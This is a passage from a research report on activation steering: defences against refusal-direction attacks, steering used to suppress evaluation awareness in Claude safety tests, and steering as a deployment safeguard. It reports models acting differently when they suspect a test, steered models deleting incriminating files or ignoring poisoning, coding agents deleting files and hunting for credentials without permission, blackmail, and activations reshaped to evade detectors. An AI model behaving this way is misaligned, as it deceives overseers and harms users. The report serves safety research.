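### A possible conflict with monitoring

Defenders also use the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues built a jailbreak detector from it, and Lee and colleagues used a similar signal to decide when to steer a model towards refusal. A defence that hides this difference from attackers might hide it from defenders too. Brugere and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reshaped a model's activations to evade detectors without changing its behaviour, and INSEP trains for that same property.

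In INSEP's own evaluation, a randomly chosen harmful request had a larger component along the refusal direction than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time on an ordinary Llama 3.2 1B. With INSEP this fell to 48.8%, so a monitor that relied on that direction would do no better than chance. But a more flexible linear classifier, which can use any direction, still ranked the two kinds of request correctly 99.9% of the time, and removing the classifier's direction did not stop the protected model refusing. At least in this model, a provider could keep a working detector without giving attackers a direction they could remove to stop refusals.

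The test was easy for the classifier, however, because the harmless requests were everyday instructions on quite different topics from the harmful ones. In the undefended model, the direction already separated the two groups at the first layer, before any processing related to refusal, and Brugere and colleagues conclude that it tracks the content of the prompt. Such a detector might recognise dangerous subjects well but struggle to tell a chemistry student from a poisoner or to catch a disguised harmful request. This is an inference, since nobody has tested the classifier on such cases.

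INSEP's effect on steering is also an inference. On the ordinary model, refusal directions estimated from different sets of prompts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. With INSEP, the average similarity was about 0.8, and the difference between the groups was much smaller. A provider who computed a refusal vector in the usual way would therefore get a weaker and less consistent one. A vector built from refusing and compliant answers, like the one Lee and colleagues used, might be less affected, because INSEP acts on activations from before the answer begins.

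The conflict could matter more as developers rely more on activations to see what a model is doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now considers this kind of monitoring more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. A company can avoid the problem on its own servers by hosting the original model and publishing only the protected copy. It would then have to guard the original, since anyone who stole it would have a version without the defence. Other companies that host the published weights would have only the protected copy, and they should test their detectors on it before relying on them.

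## Steering as a test tool in Claude system cards

A developer can also steer a model during safety tests and release it without steering. Models often detect that a scenario is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they tend to behave better when they do. Anthropic has therefore tested several Claude models while steering them to reduce evaluation awareness. It reports the results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests.

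### Why evaluation awareness distorts test results

Suppose a model recognises 80% of a developer's test scenarios as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 × 5% = 1%. If the model almost never suspects a test in real use, it will misbehave in close to 5% of similar situations, five times the measured rate.

Awareness of being tested seems to be more common in tests than in ordinary use. In simulated audits of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of it in 7.6% of the model's turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 internal coding sessions, it found signs in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because coding sessions are less dramatic than audits, and Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake.

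A developer could discard every test in which the model says it suspects it is being tested, but this works only if the model always mentions its suspicions. In most of the Mythos Preview turns with signs of awareness, the signs were only in the activations. Outside reviewers have the same difficulty, which the evaluator METR named as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. METR gave "Uncertain" as its level of agreement with the claim that the model can't hide misaligned goals.

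### Finding the directions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. During training, the model had become more likely to say that a scenario looked like a test. To find out what had changed internally, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer. They compared how active each feature was at an early point and at the end of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

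On tests for misaligned behaviour, some of the largest increases were in features for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so the increase there can't have come from the model's own remarks about being in a test.

They also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4. For each possible next token, they replaced Sonnet 4.5's score with

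amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If Sonnet 4.5 scores a word at 3 and Sonnet 4 scores it at 2, setting α = 1 raises the score to 4. Statements that it was in a test appeared more often in the amplified model's output, and often earlier. In one scenario, they appeared where Sonnet 4.5 had produced none, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may also represent suspicions that are unlikely to appear in its output.

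The researchers steered with the four features above, six more autoencoder features with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream", and four vectors derived from pairs of short prompts. In the "Testing vs. Conversation" pair, one prompt describes the assistant as being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other describes it as having a conversation with a user.

To inhibit a direction, the researchers subtracted a fixed amount of it at every token. Unlike ablation, this can overshoot. If a token's component along the direction is 1 and the software subtracts 2, the component becomes −1. Steering may therefore both remove the signal that a scenario is fake and push the model towards treating the scenario as real, possibly further than ordinary use would. The researchers adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without much damage to coherence, and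 excluded garbled transcripts.

### Sonnet 4.5 with awareness inhibited

The main test used 100 "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. Anthropic also tried scenarios about research sabotage and financial crime.

| Test | Unsteered: said it was a test | Unsteered: misaligned actions | Awareness inhibited: misaligned actions |
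|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors made the model say less often that it was being tested. Most produced misaligned actions in none of the scenarios or in 1% to 5% of them, and the highest rate was 8–9%. As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. This reduced the model's statements about being tested by less and produced no misaligned actions, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effects of the chosen features. The control is less informative about the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not scale those to the same length.

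In one honeypot, the model plays a company assistant that has been sharing proprietary techniques with students and has a chance to delete the incriminating files before a compliance scan. Unsteered Sonnet 4.5 firmly refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. With "Testing vs. Conversation" inhibited, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the steered model did not reason about the deletion, which is unusual for misbehavior without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

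The researchers also steered Sonnet 4.5 in longer audits, in which another model plays the user and sets up the situation. The steered model misbehaved mostly by going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, not by pursuing goals of its own. One audit put the model in charge of a mine, with instructions to prioritise responsible conduct over production. The unsteered model said this looked like a test and declined to take part. When the researchers inhibited the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model kept maximising production even after learning that the runoff was poisoning people downstream.

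These results explain only part of the improvement over earlier models. Unsteered Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios, and steered Sonnet 4.5 stayed below both rates. The comparison may understate the improvement, since Sonnet 4 may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, so later training seems to have improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to spot tests.

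Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but not how much the direction matters in ordinary runs. To study this, the researchers ran each honeypot ten times on the earlier version without steering. In runs where the model did not mention a test, the four features' activity predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance. Awareness probably affects behaviour in unsteered runs, but these features explain only a small part of the variation.

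### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic applied four vectors, derived from contrasting prompts, at every layer. It also changed the controls to vectors derived from pairs of unrelated sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

Only the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector had much effect on the audits. Inhibiting it moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with users' misuse and with harmful system prompts. The resulting rate was higher than unsteered Opus 4.5's but lower than Sonnet 4.5's. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage, framing someone for crimes, deception and sycophancy, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector.

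Anthropic also looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities. It inhibited both awareness and refusal directions while Opus 4.6 answered practical biology questions, and the scores did not change significantly. This is some evidence that the model was not hiding its ability, but these questions were not among the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic's policy requires.

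Steering also left Opus 4.6 with some awareness of being tested. Anthropic examined 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript with an "activation oracle", a tool that describes activations in words. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, which still remained fairly high. The near-zero blackmail rate under steering therefore doesn't show how the model would behave with no suspicion.

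The oracle's rates may be too high, because a transcript was counted as showing awareness if even one of the 50 tokens showed a sign of it. If the method gave false alarms independently on 2% of tokens, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of transcripts from a model with no awareness. A sharp drop in the rate under steering is still informative, but the absolute rate is less so.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automatically generated prompts to build three vectors related to recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Inhibiting any of them in an early version of the model moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse, but the rate stayed lower than in unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Average deception ratings also rose a little, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

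The third vector is the hardest to interpret. A prompt about an agent that behaves differently when unobserved is partly about honesty, so subtracting the vector could change the model's conduct directly as well as its awareness. Anthropic had raised this problem for Sonnet 4.5, but considered it less likely there because the prompt pairs did not mention good or bad behaviour.

Anthropic also suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, including in real use. A request that looks staged to obtain something dangerous may also look suspicious when a real criminal sends it. If so, steering that inhibits the model's awareness of being tested removes a safeguard that works in deployment, and the test overstates the risk there. Steering towards a harmless output format can similarly weaken refusals.

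### Positive emotions and destructive actions

Anthropic also used steering on Mythos Preview to look for causes of misbehaviour largely unrelated to tests. Earlier versions of the model, working as coding agents, sometimes deleted files or changed live databases without permission. The researchers collected real examples from internal sessions, cut each transcript just before the destructive action, and had the model continue under different steering vectors.

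Steering with vectors for positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering with vectors for frustration, paranoia, or traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect. In unsteered sessions, positive-emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than at similar points where the model stopped to think, which makes it less likely that the result is a side effect of steering.

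Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks. A developer who steers a coding agent towards a calm, pleasant manner could therefore make it more reckless.

A feature's label can mislead in other ways. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Strongly amplifying the feature for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search, because the model recognised the danger and refused. Inhibiting the feature also stopped it, because the model never considered searching and continued by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely, while strong amplification made it less likely.

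### A model whose deployment behaviour was known

Nobody can fully check the Claude results, because nobody knows exactly how these models would behave if they believed the test situations were real. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, by training a model to behave differently in tests, so they knew what successful steering should look like.

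The researchers chose the use of Python type hints as a deliberately harmless difference between the model's behavior in evaluation and in deployment. Type hints are short, optional notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The researchers first trained the model on documents stating that it uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and that a particular cue always means it is being tested. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings. The finished model wrote them more often in evaluations than in deployment.

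Steering suppressed this habit and made the model act as if it were deployed, even when the cue was present. The researchers built the steering vector from the original model, before it learned anything about type hints, so the vector can't have worked just by capturing the new habit. This is better evidence than the Claude tests provide that steering can act on awareness itself.

The experiment shows that the method can recover the right answer, but in a much simpler case than Claude's. A model's suspicion may come from many small details of a scenario, and its refusal to commit blackmail is probably tied to more of its training than a coding habit is. However, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering open reasoning models to change their test awareness can also affect more serious behaviour, namely their compliance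 with harmful requests.

Recognising a test and acting on that recognition may be separate. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used a model fine-tuned to behave differently in evaluations and found different directions for recognition and behaviour. Steering along one of the recognition directions made the model act more as it did in evaluations, without a matching increase in how often it mentioned being evaluated. A drop in such mentions is therefore poor evidence that steering has worked.

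### Control vectors that changed blackmail rates

A more serious challenge comes from the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team, which repeated the Opus 4.6 method on GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model in the same family as GLM-5.3. The team used a blackmail scenario from Anthropic's tests, steered at every layer, and ran mathematics and tool-use tests to check that the steering had not badly damaged the model.

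Control vectors changed the blackmail rate about as much as awareness vectors did, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post. One control vector came from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model often said it was in an evaluation, and it did not commit blackmail.

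Averaging the effects of controls can be misleading when they go in opposite directions. Suppose an awareness vector raises the blackmail rate by 8 points and four controls change it by −9, −7, +7 and +9. The average control effect is zero, so the 8 points look meaningful, but two of the four controls changed the rate by more. A developer should compare the awareness vector with the whole spread of controls, and use many of them. With 19 controls, an awareness vector no different from them would still have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest increase, so 19 is the minimum for the usual 5% standard.

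The shelf vector's effect may come from an accidental overlap with evaluation awareness, since the vector was made from a single pair of sentences and their incidental differences did not average out. "Testing vs. Conversation", the most effective vector for Opus 4.6, also came from a single pair, while the vector averaged over a variety of prompts had much less effect. The automatically generated prompts for Mythos Preview are an improvement in this respect.

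An accidental overlap would make the shelf vector a bad control but would still fit Anthropic's main claim, since more spoken awareness went with less blackmail. Other results fit less well. Some vectors reduced spoken awareness but also reduced misbehaviour in the runs where the model did not mention a test, and effects did not always grow steadily with steering strength.

The replication doesn't show that Anthropic's own controls were faulty. In the audits of Opus 4.6, the controls had much smaller effects than the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector, and the model's blackmail rate stayed near zero with every vector. According to Smith, the UK team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. The team also tried vectors that change what the model thinks an evaluation is for. In early results, these worked at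 least as well as trying to hide the evaluation.

### Models that can detect steering

A model that notices steering could take it as a sign that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. The models trained on 500 concepts and were then tested on 121 new ones. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven reported steering when there was none.

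Without this training, the same models reported at most 8.1% of the vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also cite earlier tests in which production Claude models detected added vectors only unreliably. These results give little reason to think that Claude noticed the steering in Anthropic's tests, but a future model could learn to notice it.

The learned detectors also worked poorly on vectors unlike those they were trained on. On Gemma 2 9B, they caught 64% to 96% of vectors from methods that produced directions similar to the training vectors, but at most 9% from methods that produced very different directions. The researchers added each vector at one layer and one token, whereas Anthropic steered at every token and, in the later cards, at every layer. Anthropic's steering might be easier to detect because it is applied in more places, or harder because it differs from the training examples.

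Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. When steered towards wrong answers, five of the trained models gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the original models did. The detection training also weakened refusals. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before the training.

This matters less for a test than it might seem, because a model can respond to a vector without resisting it. If the model learns that only testers steer it, noticing the steering could bring back its suspicion of being tested, which the vector was meant to suppress. None of these experiments shows a model doing this.

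Larger models may also be harder to steer without damage. In a small experiment, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found that larger models tended to become incoherent before steering changed their answers. But the experiment steered models against plain facts, and its author notes that a model's vague guess about whether it is being tested may be easier to change.

### From a steered result to real use

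When a steered model deletes incriminating files, the developer learns that the model can still do this after training. If awareness vectors increase such behaviour much more than a large set of controls does, the developer also has evidence that the original good score depended on awareness. Both findings are useful before release, and ordinary tests of Sonnet 4.5 would not have revealed either.

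The 8–9% figure was the highest result among 14 vectors, at a strength chosen to produce large effects, and every scenario offered the model a temptation, so it isn't an estimate of Sonnet 4.5's true rate of misalignment. If one real session in 10,000 offered a similar temptation and the model misbehaved in 9% of those, it would misbehave in about one session in 110,000 overall. The figure isn't a safe upper limit either, because steering may leave some awareness in place and other vectors might have a larger effect.

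Estimating a rate for real use requires data from it. Anthropic's study of destructive actions came closer to this by using actual coding sessions, but it selected sessions that had already gone wrong. A developer would also need to count how often that happens across all sessions.

Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models. Editing a prompt does not require intervening on the model's activations, so it avoids the problem of control vectors. Steering can help developers decide which tests to rewrite first, by showing where inhibiting awareness changes the model's good behaviour.

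## Steering as a safeguard in a deployment safety case

A developer that relies on steering to prevent harm after release needs a stronger argument than one that uses it to look for problems in tests. The aviation and nuclear industries widely use safety cases to make such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that presents an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it.

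### Claim, argument and evidence

According to *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a UK AI Security Institute post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, a safety case has three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. For example, a model's refusal of 1,000 harmful test requests is evidence, and the argument is the reason to think those refusals help predict how the model will respond to real attackers.

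Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case for an imaginary hosted assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise this risk above a set threshold. Three claims support it:

- Only one route to harm matters.
- The safeguards keep the risk on that route below the threshold, as long as the developer maintains them and follows its own procedures.
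- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

Each of these rests on smaller claims that someone can check, such as the claim that the people hired to attack the safeguards are more skilled than the novices they stand in for. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest step.

Among the large developers, Anthropic publishes the closest thing to such a safety case. It released its first Risk Report under the current version of its scaling policy in February 2026. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), sets out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

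Outsiders have used this structure to dispute particular steps. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this part of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted several of the August claims but rejected the claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe and explains how it has dealt with each, but he considers this poor evidence about dangers missing from the list.

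Other developers may follow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some have begun exploring safety documents inspired by safety cases. System cards are much more common, but a developer can fill one with test results without arguing that they show the risk is acceptable.

The method for writing AI safety cases is unfinished. The AI Security Institute acknowledges in its post that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model, partly because nobody knows how far test results generalise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the AI literature for partly misunderstanding what safety cases are for, and recommends methods from established safety engineering.

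### What a claim about steering needs

A developer's claim that runtime steering keeps harmful compliance below 1% in its hosted model is meaningful only if the rate is a share of harmful requests, for a named kind of harm. If the developer counted all requests and one in 10,000 were harmful, a model that carried out every harmful request would score 0.01% and pass.

The most basic evidence is a comparison of the same model with and without steering, on harmful requests that the developer did not use to build the vector. If the steered model complies with none of 300 such requests, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate for similar requests is below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would comply with none of the 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests, again with no compliance.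 Published steering safeguards are far from either rate. Lee and colleagues' conditionally steered models still failed to refuse between 9% and 30% of harmful requests, and at least a quarter of the persona jailbreaks would still have worked on Lu and colleagues' capped models.

The developer also has to show that steering has not weakened other safeguards. Goyal and Daumé chose their steering strength by how well the model told harmful-sounding requests from harmful ones, as a sensible developer might, without using any jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak test then showed that steering had made the model more vulnerable. They suggest tuning the vector on jailbreaks but warn that this may not help against new ones. The developer should therefore run the full set of safety tests, including attacks not used in tuning. The tests should also include written answers, since Harabor and colleagues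 found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage.

Steering could also interfere with a detector that reads the same activations. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the component along some direction is above 4, and steering adds 2 to that component. A harmless request that would have scored 2.5 now scores 4.5 and sets off the alarm. A developer can avoid this by reading the activations before the layer where steering acts, or by recalibrating the detector on the steered model.

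#### Attackers who adapt

An attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that steering would stop a persistent attacker.

Clymer and colleagues instead propose measuring effort, by paying a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and recording how long this takes. The red team knows at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would. Red-team members keep their accounts after doing something that would normally get them banned, but the developer adds the time they would have lost to a ban.

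The developer then uses these times to estimate risk. Let p(t) be an attacker's chance of causing the harm after time t, Q the number of requests they make per day, and E(r) the extra days they need to get r requests past the safeguards. Then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

With the safeguards, an attacker gets the same help, but later. Suppose someone needs 100 answers, gets 5 a day, and then has a 20% chance of success. This takes 20 days without the safeguards, and 50 if they add 30 days. If ten people a year would try, and all would spend 20 days but only a quarter would spend 50, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 2 to 0.5 a year. Subtracting the successes expected if the model did not exist gives the model's own contribution.

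Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so a developer shouldn't put much weight on the second digit of its estimates. It still suggests a useful test for steering. A developer could run the red-team exercise with steering on and off to measure how many days of an attacker's time steering adds, separately from the filters and bans around it.

#### Long conversations and new versions

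Tests on single requests are also a poor guide to long conversations, where a user can work towards a harmful request gradually. Lee and colleagues' trigger checks the prompt once, so it can miss harm that first appears partway through an answer. A safety case needs tests of whole conversations with steering on, scored at every turn for harmful content and for the repetition that Herbster and colleagues saw with constant addition.

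The developer has to repeat the steering tests after every update to the model, because a result for one version is evidence about that version only. A developer computes a steering vector from one set of weights, and further training can change what that direction does or how strongly ordinary text activates it. Changing the strength to compensate isn't a safe substitute for retesting, given that Hewitt built a vector that steers towards four different tasks at four strengths. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests, from a small experiment, that steering may also become harder on larger models.

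A provider can at least replace a vector quickly, without retraining anything. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer promises to correct rising risks within a month. In their simulation, risk crosses the threshold three months after a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard appears. Those numbers come from example settings, but a provider could comfortably prepare a new vector within a month, with most of the time spent testing it properly.

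#### Knowing when it has stopped working

A safeguard can fail because it isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in the August Risk Report. A missing steering vector might be even harder to notice, because the model would still give fluent, helpful answers.

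The evidence here consists of logs of which vector the software applied to each request, and known test requests that the developer regularly sends through the live system. Both have to cover staff, contractors and outside testers as well as customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

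Steering can also stop working while still running as designed, for instance because attackers have found a way round it. Detecting this requires a separate monitor that judges the model's answers. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, so the monitor needs testing too.

### One harmful request in 10,000

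Suppose a hosted model with conditional steering receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. The steering trigger catches 95% of the harmful requests and fires by mistake on 1% of the rest.

| | Trigger fires | Trigger does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

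If the vector makes the model refuse every time, steering stops 95 harmful requests and disturbs 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the requests it acts on are harmful, because harmful requests are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more false triggers than correct ones. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same trigger would be correct about half the times it fired.

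The trigger in the example also misses five of the 100 harmful requests. If the unsteered model complies with them, the harmful compliance rate is 5%, not the 1% the developer claims. A more sensitive trigger would catch some of those five but would normally disturb more harmless users.

These error rates are realistic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that Anthropic has used since June, in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of the conversation after each response. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so these figures measure agreement with it. On the imaginary traffic above, detecting 78% of harmful conversations at that false-positive rate would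 produce 78 correct flags and 9,999 false ones.

Anthropic can tolerate that because a flag doesn't change the answer. Each assessment includes a priority score for human review, so reviewers can start with the worst cases. By contrast, a false alarm in a steering system immediately gives the user a refusal or an odd answer.

A second detector would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first but made independent mistakes, it would flag about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests out of the 10,094, so nearly half of the steered requests would be harmful. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real detectors tend to make the same mistakes. A chemistry student's question, for example, can look suspicious to both. The 9,999 false alarms from the first detector would also matter much less if steering only nudged answers back towards the assistant's usual character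 instead of making the model refuse.

### Classifiers and probes already in use

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed using activation steering as a safeguard in a production model. Goodfire and Anthropic have let outside developers steer hosted models, but as a feature rather than a safeguard. A provider could steer a hosted model without telling anyone, so the lack of confirmation is weak evidence that nobody does it. But GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, groups current practice into five categories, none of which is steering: data filtering, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and pre-deployment evaluations.

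Developers do report using classifiers and probes. Anthropic says its generally released models ship with classifiers that run on Claude's inputs. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations without changing them. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) cites work on probes as a practical safeguard, including a reported deployment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | What happens when it fires | Cost of a false alarm | Production use |
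|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output classifier | Software blocks the request or answer | A harmless user gets a refusal | Reported for Claude |
| Activation probe | Other software gets a score and decides what to do | Depends on that decision | Reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Self-assessment | The conversation may go to human review | A reviewer's time | Reported for Claude |
| Activation steering | The model's remaining computation changes | An altered answer or a refusal | None confirmed |

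Probes have an advantage over steering in a safety case because adding one can't weaken the model's refusals. The developer has to show only that the probe detects what it should and that the response to an alarm is sound. With steering, the developer also has to show what else the vector changes.

Steering seems to add little for plainly harmful requests, because once a trigger has recognised one, blocking it is simpler and more predictable than pushing the model towards a refusal. The case for steering is stronger when there is nothing to block, as in Lu and colleagues' conversations with a user who was becoming delusional. A filter could have ended that conversation, but the capped model continued it more sensibly. A developer who wants to rely on steering would do better to start with a claim about the model's behaviour in such conversations than with one about its compliance with harmful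 requests.

### Why the claim fails for open weights

Clymer and colleagues argue that the safeguards will stay in place partly because nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. This is reasonable for a hosted model but false for one with open weights, because a user can run it without the steering. The developer also can't keep the promise to fix problems within a month, because it can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

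Users can also steer a model to stop refusing harmful requests. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from models in four open-weight families and tested them as agents that carry out tasks with tools. The original models refused between 29% and 85% of the harmful tasks, while the modified ones refused at most 3%. The modified models largely kept their general knowledge and their accuracy in using tools, and the modified gpt-oss-120b completed up to 73% of the harmful tasks. Most earlier tests of abliteration measured single answers, so this is useful evidence that an abliterated model can still carry out longer tasks.

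A company that hosts an open-weight model could still truthfully claim that steering keeps harmful compliance low on its own service, but this would be weak evidence about the risk from the model, because an attacker who meets the steering there can run the same weights elsewhere without it. The developer of an open-weight model needs a different safety case. It could argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm even with its refusals removed, or that society has become resilient enough to cope. Clymer and colleagues mention the resilience argument but leave it outside their example.

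### Turning deception down

The most ambitious proposal for steering in deployment is to run models with their honesty vectors turned up and their deception vectors turned down. The hope is to undo some of the effects of reinforcement learning, which sometimes rewards a model for cheating or hiding sloppy work. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives the main argument for the proposal. Telling a sufficiently deceptive model to be honest may achieve nothing, but steering acts directly on its activations and doesn't need its cooperation.

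A second argument for steering a model only after training is that a model steered during training might learn ways of cheating that the vector doesn't affect. This is a good reason, but it weakens over time if the developer trains later models on steered conversations or picks the candidate model that looks best under steering.

Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector made models more truthful under pressure, which is some evidence that the proposal could work. But those models were lying because a prompt or the rules of a game gave them a reason to. The post that makes the case for steering also points out that if a model behaves harmfully on only a few inputs, its developer may have no examples of the harmful behaviour to build a vector from. The vectors it studies need only one example, but the developer still has to find it.

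A vector's side effects are hard to predict from its name, as Li and colleagues found for personality traits. A deception vector may also be active when a model writes a villain's dialogue, plays poker or keeps a customer's information confidential, so a developer would have to check that the steered model can still do these things. Steering against the vector could also remove a warning sign, because a deception probe at a later layer would give a lower reading even if the model were no more honest.

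Some vectors also raise an ethical question. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made Claude Mythos Preview take fewer destructive actions, so a developer could use one as an easy safeguard in every session. If the model can have experiences, that might mean keeping it in distress for millions of hours to reduce file deletions. Nobody knows whether it can, but Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to include a model welfare assessment in the same system card.

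Vectors for caution and perfectionism also reduced destructive actions, and caution doesn't obviously involve suffering. It would be sensible for the developer to try those first, and to use a vector for a negative emotion only if nothing else worked and the harm it prevented was serious.
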